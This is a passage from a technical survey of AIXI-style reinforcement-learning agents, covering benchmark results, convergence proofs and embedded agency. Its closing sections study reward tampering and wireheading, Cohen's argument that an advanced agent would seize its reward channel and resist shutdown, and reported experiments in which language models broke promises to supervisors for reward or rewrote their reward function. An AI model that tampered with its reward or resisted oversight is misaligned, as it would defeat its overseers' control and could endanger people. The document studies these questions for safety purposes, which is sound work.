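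The horizon limits this benefit. In the experiments it was between 2 and 12 steps, and the agent's planning gave no value to information that would become useful only after that. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent take random actions while it was learning, with a probability that fell over time. In one maze this probability started at 99.9% and was still 37% after 10,000 steps. Much of the exploration thus came from random actions, as in DQN, rather than from Bayesian planning.

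At each step, the agent searches for an action (or picks one at random), carries it out, receives a percept and updates the trees. The time per step does not increase as the agent takes more steps.

### Results on small tasks

Veness and colleagues let the agent learn with random exploration, then switched the exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 steps. The table shows what the agent needed to reach nearly optimal play. The last column gives the score when the tree search was replaced by a simpler search that used the same number of simulations but assumed random actions after the first one.

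| Task | Steps of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | Simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with 4 cells in a row | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
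| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In most of these tasks, the agent cannot observe something important. Every observation is the same in the row of cells and in the grid, so the agent has to work out its position from its own moves and rewards. The opponent in rock-paper-scissors always repeats "rock" after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. Kuhn poker uses only three cards, and the agent's best possible average reward against its opponent in that game is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent reached this average, but needed five million steps.

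In the tiger task, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door and 10 for opening the other. It can also listen, which has a reward of −1 and indicates the right door with probability 0.85. After listening once, opening the indicated door has an expected reward of 0.85 · 10 − 0.15 · 100 = −6.5. If listening again indicates the same door, the probability that it is the right one rises to about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening it rises to about 6.7. Listening is therefore worth the penalty only as part of a longer plan.

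The extended version requires more planning. The agent can listen only while sitting but must stand up before it can open a door, and the gold is worth 30. The simpler search failed here because it assumed that every action after the first would be random. Opening a door at random loses 35 on average, so standing up received a low value. The search's score of −0.97 is about what an agent would get by listening forever. On most of the other tasks, the two searches did about equally well. Veness and colleagues suggest that learning an accurate model mattered more than deep planning on these tasks.

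They also compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other agents that learn from histories. U-Tree splits histories into separate states when a statistical test shows that the split helps predict future reward, then calculates a value for each state. Active-LZ builds contexts the way Lempel–Ziv compression does and stores a value for each. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or outperformed both on every task. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it could not play tic-tac-toe because it would have had to go through every possible percept at each step. U-Tree did well on most tasks, but its tests took so long that two days of training covered only 50,000 steps.

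The comparison has weaknesses. There was no public version of U-Tree, so Veness and colleagues had to write their own and make many design choices. They also chose the context depth, horizon and exploration schedule of MC-AIXI-CTW separately for each task, whereas AIXI's only settings are its lifetime and universal machine. They did not test any neural networks.

The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states. The agent received only 16 bits of observation per step, which showed nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, food it could see or smell, and whether a power pill was active. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its score was still rising with more experience and simulations.

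### One good set of states

Feature reinforcement learning, which Hutter introduced in 2009, replaces AIXI's mixture of environments with a single summary that maps each history to a state. The agent searches for the summary that gives the sequences of states and rewards the shortest code, then treats the states as those of a Markov decision process.

Suppose the farmer who sees only bare earth has planted 100 times, half of them after a season of rest, in random order. If the summary has one state, the harvests of 6 and 1 look like coin flips, and coding them with the estimator from the context trees takes about 104 bits. If the state is the last action, each harvest is predictable, and coding them all takes about 7 bits. Coding the states adds only a few bits, because the farmer's actions determine them. The second summary is clearly better, and it is also the one that makes Q-learning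 work.

In 2011 Phuong Nguyen, Peter Sunehag and Hutter tested this approach with a random search over suffix trees, followed by Q-learning on the resulting states. Their agent outperformed U-Tree and Active-LZ and was competitive with MC-AIXI-CTW, while using less time and memory. A year later they replaced the random search with an exact calculation of the best tree. The new agent found policies as good as those of MC-AIXI-CTW on six tasks, including Pac-Man, in about a tenth of the time.

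An agent can therefore drop both the mixture and the planning on tasks of this size and lose little reward. Keeping a single model removes AIXI's reason to explore, but random actions can make up for this in small mazes, where the agent can recover from every mistake.

### Compression on Atari games

Compress and Control, which Veness, Marc Bellemare, Hutter and others presented in 2014, uses compression to estimate values directly. For each action and each possible return, a compression model learns which states tend to come before that return. Applying Bayes' rule to these models then gives the probability of each return in the current state.

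Suppose a player of Pong will either win or lose the next point, and that moving up has led to each result equally often. If the current screen is three times as probable under the model for wins as under the model for losses, the chance of winning the point is 75%. With a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1, the value of moving up is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The method learns from actual returns over a limited number of steps, so it needs neither a search nor Bellman updates. It evaluates the agent's current policy, and the agent improves by favouring actions with higher values.

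The researchers tried three kinds of model on a few Atari games. All three were too simple to capture how the games work, but the estimated values were accurate enough for the agent to play effectively. This result shows that compression methods can handle screen images to some extent, but not that they can compete with DQN over the full range of games.

Context trees have also been useful within a network agent. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues used a relative of context tree weighting to estimate how unfamiliar each Atari screen was, and gave a version of DQN a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The agent explored far more of Montezuma's Revenge, a game on which DQN's random actions had failed.

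### Contexts made of logical features

The latest bits of a history are often not the most informative. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* proposed replacing them with the answers to yes-or-no questions about the whole history, and showed that context tree weighting remains efficient when this is done. In 2022, Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Kee Siong Ng developed the idea with an agent that takes its questions from a formal logic that can describe complicated structures. In an epidemic, for example, a question might be whether more than 5% of the tests in the past week were positive.

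Such a logic can generate far more questions than an agent can use. Yang-Zhao and colleagues select a small set with a criterion adapted from feature reinforcement learning and apply context tree weighting to the resulting states. In their experiments, the agent learned to control epidemics on large contact networks. This environment is much larger than the earlier mazes and card games, but people still had to supply the vocabulary from which the agent built its questions.

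In 2023 Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter let a human operator add new models while the agent was running. The agent keeps a mixture over the changing set and shifts weight towards the models that do well. This helps when all of the agent's original models are wrong, provided the operator can think of a better one.

### Why large inputs remain difficult

Veness and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. Each of DQN's frames, for example, has 7,056 pixels. At eight bits per pixel, a 96-bit context covers only 12 of them, which would rarely include the ball in Pong. A deeper tree could cover more pixels, but it would divide the agent's experience among an enormous number of contexts.

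Each context has its own counts, so data from one screen improves predictions for a nearly identical screen only through the shorter contexts they share. A neural network uses the same weights for every screen, so it can learn from screens that never recur exactly.

Planning adds to the difficulty, because MC-AIXI-CTW generates every bit of every simulated percept. In Pac-Man, 500 simulations of 4 steps, at 24 bits per step, require 48,000 bits per decision. With DQN's frames, 500 simulations of 10 steps would require about 280 million bits, and generating each bit would require updating a path through a tree. MuZero avoids this computation by predicting only rewards, values and action probabilities.

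Exact Bayesian averaging is therefore computationally feasible only for model classes with a convenient structure, and images do not fit the structure of context trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues found, however, that neural networks can imitate context trees, at least on sequences of the length they trained on.

Some later research on AIXI approximations uses such networks, and some drops the computationally demanding search. In 2026 Kim and Lee kept the context trees but used them to predict returns instead of percepts, and compared the resulting agent, AIQI-CTW, with MC-AIXI-CTW.

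## Universal agents that learn values instead of planning

MC-AIXI-CTW has the same two main parts as AIXI, a model of the environment and a search through possible futures, while a Q-network has neither. It was long unclear whether AIXI's guarantees depend on these parts, because every agent proven optimal in general environments used a model. Kim and Lee point out that researchers had repeatedly listed a proof of optimality for a model-free agent as an open problem.

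Two recent agents, Self-AIXI and AIQI, do without AIXI's search over future actions. Self-AIXI still uses a model of the environment, but AIQI doesn't. Both have to predict the consequences of their own future behaviour, which AIXI doesn't need to do because it plans that behaviour.

### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, gave their agent two Bayesian mixtures. One is AIXI's mixture ξ over environments. The other, ζ (zeta), is a mixture over policies that learns to predict the agent's own actions. The value of an action is then

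Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · (r + γ · Σ ζ(a′ | haor) · Q(haor, a′))

AIXI's equation takes a maximum over the next action a′, while Self-AIXI's averages over the actions that ζ predicts. Self-AIXI maximises only once, when it picks its current action. The best action is worth at least as much as the average one, so each choice is at least as good as the behaviour ζ predicted. The mixture ζ then learns from that choice, and the next improvement starts from a better prediction. MuZero does something similar when it trains its network to imitate the results of its own search. Catt and colleagues wanted to give this kind of training a theoretical basis.

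In the lever example, Self-AIXI's choice depends on how well it expects to use what it learns. Suppose 100 pulls remain, and ζ predicts that after trying the right lever, the agent will choose the better lever on 80% of later pulls. Trying the right lever is then worth 0.2 + 99 · 0.5 = 49.7. If ζ also predicts that the agent will keep pulling left after a left pull, starting with the left lever is worth 50, so Self-AIXI pulls left. If the predicted share were 100%, trying the right lever would be worth 59.6, as it is for AIXI. Self-AIXI switches to the right lever when the predicted share rises above about 81%.

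Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. In every environment of the class, the expected difference between the two agents' values in the mixture ξ goes to zero along the histories that Self-AIXI produces. They argue that ζ learns to predict the agent's behaviour, so the agent's improvement over ζ's prediction must shrink to zero. If no change to a single action can improve a policy after any history, the policy satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal.

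However, ζ learns only from histories that occur, while this last step also concerns histories that follow actions the agent avoids. Catt and colleagues cover those histories with an assumption they call "sensible off-policy". It requires that, on average, the largest expected shortfall from optimal value that any next action could lead to is less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the agent's own next action. With γ = 0.99, the largest shortfall can be at most about 1% greater than the agent's own.

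### Sink or swim

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) criticises two assumptions in this proof. The first is that the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class, which they acknowledged as a limitation. The second is the off-policy assumption, which Wyeth wrote "essentially assumes the conclusion".

In Wyeth's example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.9, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If ζ assigns swimming a probability of 80%, jumping in is worth only 0.8, so the agent stays. It never finds out that it would have swum, so ζ never improves. AIXI would jump, because it plans to swim as part of the same decision.

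Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy assumption with a more transparent one, that the agent is almost certain it will keep choosing actions in the same way. Wyeth later marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

Kim and Lee repaired the result in 2026 by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability τ. The islander then jumps in sooner or later and usually swims, and ζ learns from this. Without the off-policy assumption, they prove that the agent eventually stays within ε of optimal value, where ε depends on τ. A random move can also drown the islander. The theorem allows this, as do other results on asymptotic optimality. The repaired proof still requires the agent's own policy to be in the class.

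Catt and colleagues also tested self-prediction in a version of MC-AIXI-CTW. The original agent completes each simulated future with random actions, while theirs used a second context tree model to predict its own. Both agents ran once on each of five tasks for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. On three tasks, self-prediction clearly raised the average reward over the last 2,000 steps:

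| Task | Random actions in simulations | Predicted actions in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The two agents did not perform significantly differently on rock-paper-scissors or Kuhn poker. Both still used tree search, so the experiment shows that self-prediction can improve tree search but does not test whether it can replace it.

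### AIQI: a mixture over predictors of return

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction"), has no model of the environment. Its hypotheses are return predictors, which assign a probability to each possible return given a history and an action. AIQI averages the predictors in a Bayesian mixture and gives more weight to those that predicted past returns well.

AIQI counts only the rewards of the next H steps and rounds the result down to one of M levels, so that the number of possible returns is finite. It scales returns to between 0 and 1, and values in the rest of this section use the same range.

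Returns arrive late, which is a problem for a Bayesian predictor that processes a sequence in order. If H is 3, the return for step 20 includes the rewards of steps 20, 21 and 22. When the agent chooses its action at step 21, it doesn't yet know the returns for steps 19 and 20.

Kim and Lee solve this by inserting returns into the history only at every Nth step, where N is at least H. With N = 4, the predictor for step 21 reads all past actions and percepts, but only the returns for steps 17, 13, 9, 5 and 1. The latest of these covers steps 17 to 19, so it is already known. Step 22 uses another predictor, which reads the returns for steps 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2. AIQI therefore needs to rotate through N mixtures, each of which learns from only one return in N.

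AIQI calculates the expected return of every action and takes the action with the highest, except that with probability τ it picks an action at random. Like Compress and Control, it learns from returns it actually received, so it avoids bootstrapping, one of the conditions behind the diverging values of Q-networks.

### How small losses add up

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin ε, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of optimal. The theorem holds for every environment in a class, provided the predictors have a grain of truth for each one. The table lists the required settings, using γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1 as an example.

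| Setting | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a random action, τ | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Levels of return, M | at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 10,000 |
| Steps counted in a return, H | γᴴ at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 917 |
| Number of mixtures, N | at least H + ln(ε/5)/ln γ | 1,307 |

Because of the grain of truth, AIQI's estimates approach the actual Q-values of its own policy, apart from small errors from rounding and the limited horizon. These Q-values only measure how well AIQI does if it keeps following that policy, so the proof still has to show that the policy is close to optimal.

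Define the one-step loss as the amount AIQI could gain by choosing its current action better and then continuing with its own policy. This loss is small because AIQI nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates are nearly right. Bellman's equation then relates the one-step loss to the full shortfall. For any given action, the optimal Q-value and AIQI's own Q-value include the same expected next reward. The reward cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which leaves only the discounted shortfall at the next step. It follows that

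shortfall now ≤ one-step loss now + γ · (expected shortfall at the next step)

where the expectation assumes a particular next action, the one for which the two Q-values differ most. Applying the inequality to its own last term L times gives

shortfall ≤ d · (1 + γ + γ² + …) + γᴸ ≤ d/(1 − γ) + γᴸ

if no expected one-step loss exceeds d. In the example, rounding, the limited horizon and random actions add at most 0.0006 to each one-step loss. Over all steps, this adds up to at most 0.06. The last term, γᴸ, is at most 0.02 for L = 391. That leaves 0.02 for errors in the predictions, which shrink as the agent learns.

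The inequality involves actions that AIQI might never choose, which is the same difficulty as in the proof for Self-AIXI. Random actions solve it by giving every sequence of k actions a probability of at least (τ/number of actions)ᵏ. If the predictions stayed wrong after some sequence, the error would also contribute to the average over AIQI's own behaviour. The proof also requires N to be larger than H, so that the predictor for a step up to N − H steps ahead doesn't depend on any return still unknown.

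AIXI lacks this guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter's example with "up" and "down" shows that no deterministic policy can achieve it for every ε below ¼. AIQI's advantage here comes from its random actions, since Self-AIXI has a similar guarantee once it also acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value in the mixture ξ also eventually comes within ε of AIXI's, so an agent can behave near-optimally in the long run without a model of the environment.

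The theorem does not specify how long this takes. If AIQI prefers "up" in that example and makes one random move in 10,000, the chance that the necessary run of 29 "down" actions starts at a given step is less than 1 in 10¹²⁴.

### An agent that must contain itself

AIQI's grain-of-truth condition is harder to meet than AIXI's, which concerns only the environment. AIQI's returns also depend on AIQI's later actions, so each of its classes must contain the true probabilities of returns under AIQI's own policy. That policy depends on the mixture of everything in the classes.

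Adding predictors to the class does not automatically help. The mixture of all computable return predictors, for instance, is incomputable. An agent that acts on this mixture may behave in ways that no computable predictor describes, in which case the class does not contain a correct predictor.

Game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the same problem in 1993 for players who try to learn each other's strategies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then always defect. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is also one of them, so the class has a grain of truth. If the players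 also consider "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to find a much larger class. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. This one answers questions of the form "Does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T itself may consult the oracle.

A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by answering yes with probability ½. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the definition allows either answer when the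 true probability equals the threshold in the question.

Programs that can use the oracle can calculate mixtures of such programs and choose the best action for a mixture. AIQI can therefore use the class of all return predictors that are computable with the oracle. If the environment is also computable with the oracle, so are AIQI's policy and the true probabilities of its returns, and the class includes those probabilities. AIQI has to break ties at random because the oracle cannot reliably determine whether two values are exactly equal.

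No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable one exists. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends this work, and uses it to construct a version of Self-AIXI whose policy class contains its own policy, which answers Wyeth's first objection. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their percepts and their own actions with one joint model.

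### AIQI-CTW against MC-AIXI-CTW

The proof does not cover AIQI-CTW, the version of AIQI that runs on a computer. Its context trees may not contain the true probabilities of its returns, and it sets N equal to H, which leaves out the extra steps the proof needs.

Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the tasks that Veness and colleagues had used. Each agent ran eight times per task. The last column gives the number of simulations that Veness and colleagues used for nearly optimal play.

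| Task | Return predictors | Levels of return | Simulations per decision by MC-AIXI-CTW | Simulations for nearly optimal play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 9 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 9 | 200 | 250 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 13 | 40 | 500 |

AIQI-CTW did better than MC-AIXI-CTW on all three tasks with the same computing time. It decides much faster because it doesn't search. In the grid, it calculates the probabilities of 13 returns for each of 4 actions, or 52 numbers per decision, while MC-AIXI-CTW simulates up to 40 · 12 = 480 future steps, bit by bit.

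However, AIQI-CTW played for 100,000 steps and MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000, of which the first 5,000 were its learning period. In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW was still set to choose about 95% of its actions at random at the end of that period. In Kuhn poker, Veness and colleagues' agent had needed five million steps to play nearly optimally. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. Their results support learning values when computing time is scarce and experience is easy to gather, but do not show that AIQI-CTW learns more from each step.

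### Learning from someone else's behaviour

AIQI's guarantee applies only if AIQI learns from its own behaviour. Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies also covers an AIXI that learns from a history another policy produced. Kim and Lee prove that the theorem does not hold for AIQI.

In the simplest version of the counterexample, each episode has two steps, with a reward after the second. Playing action 1 twice earns a reward of 1, while playing 1 and then anything else earns 0. Any other first action leads to a reward of 0.3, whatever the second action is. The best policy is always to play 1.

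Suppose AIQI learns from the record of a player who followed a first 1 with a second 1 only 15% of the time. Its return predictors correctly learn that a first 1 led to an average reward of 0.15, and any other first action to 0.3. AIQI therefore never starts with 1, except in its occasional random moves, and earns about 0.3 per episode instead of 1. More data from the same player would not help. The predictions already describe accurately what happens if the player's habits continue, even though AIQI itself would follow a first 1 with another 1.

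A Bellman optimality update avoids this mistake by using the value of the best next action, whichever action the player took. Suppose a table has a separate entry for each sequence of actions within an episode. Without discounting, which affects both first actions equally, the values are as follows.

| First action | AIQI's estimate | Bellman optimality update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 · 1 + 0.85 · 0 = 0.15 | max(1, 0) = 1 |
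| Any other | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The player tried the sequence 1, 1 often enough for its entry to become correct, and the update carries that value back to the first action. AIQI would also recover if it chose its own actions. Whenever a random move started an episode with 1, AIQI would nearly always play 1 again, and its estimate of the value of playing 1 first would rise towards 1.

The Bellman update works here because the table stores a separate value for each history. Suppose the player took only two actions, choosing the first at random and, if the first was not 1, the second at random too. A learner that forgot the first action would find that playing 1 on the second step earned 0.46 on average and the other action 0.11. The target for both first actions would then be 0.46, and the learner could not tell which was better. Replacing the table with a network also brings back the risk that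 the update makes values diverge. AIQI avoids that risk by using actual returns, but this prevents it from improving on the behaviour in a recording.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, describes an agent that learns to imitate the behaviour of others, without values or planning. Each hypothesis is a program that generates whole histories, including the actions. Like AIXI, the agent does not treat its own actions as evidence when it updates the programs' weights. It then draws a program according to these weights and takes the action that the program would generate. The target is the action the world would have produced in the agent's place, such as a demonstrator's next move. If the world sometimes demonstrates such actions and sometimes leaves them to the agent, the total divergence between the agent's behaviour and the target is finite for any computable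 target. For a deterministic target, the expected number of mismatches is also finite. The agent treats reward as just one kind of observation. It can learn to maximise reward if taught to, but if its teacher always pulls the left lever, it will learn to do the same, even if the right lever gives more reward.

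## Reward, and agents that are part of their environment

Ortega's imitator pursues reward only if its teacher does, whereas AIXI always pursues reward and nothing else. AIXI's formula ranks actions by the sum of the reward numbers in its percepts, regardless of what the designers meant those numbers to measure. If AIXI could raise the numbers by taking over the device that produces them, that would count as success.

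Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and receives a reward of 0.5 per step for doing its job. Rewiring the device that delivers the reward would take 10 steps without reward, and every later step would give a reward of 1. The agent would receive 90 in total by rewiring the device, compared with 50 by doing its job. Researchers call this wireheading, and Aslanides describes it as "almost by definition" the most rational course for an agent that maximises reward.

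Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns reward in ways its designers did not intend. Wireheading is a special case in which the agent corrupts the measurement of reward itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes wireheading from cases where the reward function works as designed but captures the goal poorly. Designers can address those cases with a better reward function, but to prevent wireheading they have to keep the reward signal out of the agent's control. In practice, a reward function is often a computer program, and people can see ways to tamper with it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds no reason in principle why an advanced agent could not do the same.

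### The box and the camera

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how it receives its reward, and that people would probably not survive this. They summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. In their example, a magic box displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to the agent as its reward.

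Every past reward matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded. To find out which one determines the reward, the agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will conclude that reward depends on what the camera records, and will maximise the recorded number from then on. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls the box explanation the distal model and the camera explanation the proximal model. The argument needs six assumptions, listed here with a case in which each would fail.

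| Assumption about the agent | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | An agent with one narrow task, which never has to work out what earns reward |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
| It does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible | A chess program |
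| It can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about the next few rewards |
| Its actions offer some way to gain enough power to secure its reward | An agent that can only move chess pieces |
| It can beat less capable opponents in any game that it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than the people who oppose it |

AIXI meets the first two assumptions by definition. Whether it meets the next two depends on the same calculation as for the two levers. Suppose the test loses 0.5 in reward if the distal model is right, and controlling the camera raises the reward from 0.5 to 1 per step if the proximal model is right. AIXI then runs the test if the number of remaining steps exceeds 2 to the power of the difference in length between the models.

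For an agent that deals with cameras and computers every day, the proximal model might need only ten extra bits, so looking about a thousand steps ahead would be enough to justify the test. A chess program's proximal model would have to describe a planet and a computer as well as the rules of chess. If that took 100 extra bits, no realistic lifetime would be long enough to justify the test. An agent that looked only five steps ahead would run the test only if the proximal model needed at most two extra bits.

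A designer could try to teach the agent that the paper does not count by pressing a button whenever something blocks the camera. Cohen replies that the proximal model can be changed to "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which fits the data just as well and is only slightly longer. Many such measures together might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and Cohen would like others to study this approach.

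The danger to people comes from the last two assumptions. An agent with a long horizon could always make permanent maximum reward slightly more likely by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, or from people who want to switch the agent off. Even raising the probability from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 would be an improvement. Secretly overwriting the memory cell that holds the reward would not be enough, because people might notice and shut the agent down. Cohen also doubts that other advanced agents could guard against this, since an agent that would tamper with its own reward has no reason to refuse to take part.

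### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects this picture for trained networks. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner accepts that AIXI is a reward optimiser and that it would kill people and wirehead forever, but sees no evidence that real training produces anything close to AIXI.

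The essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which use reward only to calculate how to change the weights. In Turner's example, a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising trash and grabbing it. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would not put any trash away, and would change the weights so that the robot pressed buttons in future instead of collecting trash. A robot whose decisions are about trash therefore has no reason to press it.

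Turner argues that training selects for anything that accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward, in answer to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent receives reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

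Turner also does not accept an appeal to the convergence theorems for value learning. These theorems assume that the agent tries every action in every state, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A Q-learner has to discover tampering by accident or generalise from similar experience. AIXI, by contrast, can plan to tamper with its reward without ever having done so, if a program consistent with its history predicts the result.

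Cohen's reply to Hear This Idea is about agents that have to work out new tasks as they go. An agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games can do well only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what to aim for. It might then tamper with that observation. Cohen doesn't object to saying that a chess program simply wants to win. In Cohen's terms, the program is certain that reward comes from winning, which means the same thing. The remaining disagreement is about whether training gives more general agents an equally strong bias towards the intended task.

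### Evidence from language models

An agent that pursues reward and one that pursues the intended task behave identically as long as doing the task earns the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that described what the grader rewards, and compared how the copies behaved.

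In one test, a late training version of OpenAI's o3 had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. It broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% when they said that it rewards honesty. This motive was often explicit in its written reasoning. In another experiment, behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version trained to exploit flaws in its grading.

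The o3 result counts against the idea that a network doesn't take reward into account once reward has shaped it. When the documents favoured honesty, the model gave up completing the task in 91% of cases, which resembles the choice in Turner's definition. But a model might also keep a promise for its own sake, and neither experiment gave a model control over its reward. The models learned about the grader from documents rather than by testing it, and they tried to satisfy it rather than take it over. The evidence therefore supports the first part of Cohen's argument, that agents can come to track the source of their reward, much more than it supports the rest of the argument.

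In 2022 Turner assumed that a network would learn about its task long before it learned about reward. But language models already know the concept of reward from their training text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner therefore now considers reward optimisers more likely, but still expects that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming its tests, and the model then rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

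### The player outside the game

To tamper with a camera, an agent must understand the machinery that delivers its reward. AIXI can learn about that machinery but cannot represent itself as part of it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this kind of separation between agent and environment with Alexei, who affects a video game only through the controller. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, likewise compare AIXI to a video-game player, who has no reason to think that the game is simulating them.

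AIXI's formula separates the agent from its environment by taking a maximum over actions at every future step. AIXI therefore assumes that it will keep choosing the best action whatever happens in the environment. Its hypotheses cannot fully correct this assumption, because they cover only computable worlds. AIXI is not computable, so no hypothesis describes a world in which a machine runs AIXI.

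Critics worry that a physical AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. AIXI does consider programs under which its actions have no effect after the anvil falls. But nothing guarantees that these programs have enough weight beforehand to deter it, and it can't learn from the experiment once its computer is destroyed.

An early forum discussion gave two more examples, both about a robot that runs AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. In one game, the robot can trade goods worth $1 for goods worth $100, but the other party agrees only if part of the robot's memory contains a simple program that is certain to complete the trade. A short program written for the game passes this check, but AIXItl never does, however long it trains, because it controls the robot's output but not the memory that holds its own code.

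In the other game, a robot and its partner earn 2 each if they cooperate. The robot can earn 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but working out how requires a long computation that heats up its processor. The partner defects if it detects heat, and then both earn 1. AIXItl runs through a vast number of programs at every step, so it heats up even if it goes on to cooperate.

One participant replied that the wiring was at fault, and that a machine could run AIXItl's output as a program and then restore AIXItl from a backup. This would let AIXItl rewrite the robot's memory, though its predictions still would not reflect that its survival depended on the backup. Another participant pointed out that people can't reprogram their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat either.

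Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil, arguing that people once believed in immaterial souls and still took care of their bodies. But people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Designers could give AIXI a similar warning by reducing its reward whenever its hardware is at risk.

Wyeth has proposed a variant of AIXI that could learn about its hardware from interference. If engineers disturb the computer and change the agent's actions, the usual version treats these actions as poor choices that reveal nothing about the world. The variant recalculates what it would have chosen and compares this with what it sees its body do. After some harmless interference, it could infer that an anvil dropped on the computer would change its actions permanently.

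### One mixture for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter also studied joint AIXI, the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. It uses Solomonoff's mixture over whole histories, so the same programs must predict both the percepts and the agent's actions. A program gains weight by predicting an action well. If two programs have equal weight and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the agent's latest action, they hold 90% and 10% of their combined weight before the next percept arrives.

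This can interfere with learning even in a very simple environment. Suppose the reward is always equal to the latest action, which is 0 or 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct rewards falls to zero as the history grows. AIXI's mixture takes the actions as given, so the program "copy the action" never loses its starting weight, and the probability of the correct rewards cannot fall below that weight.

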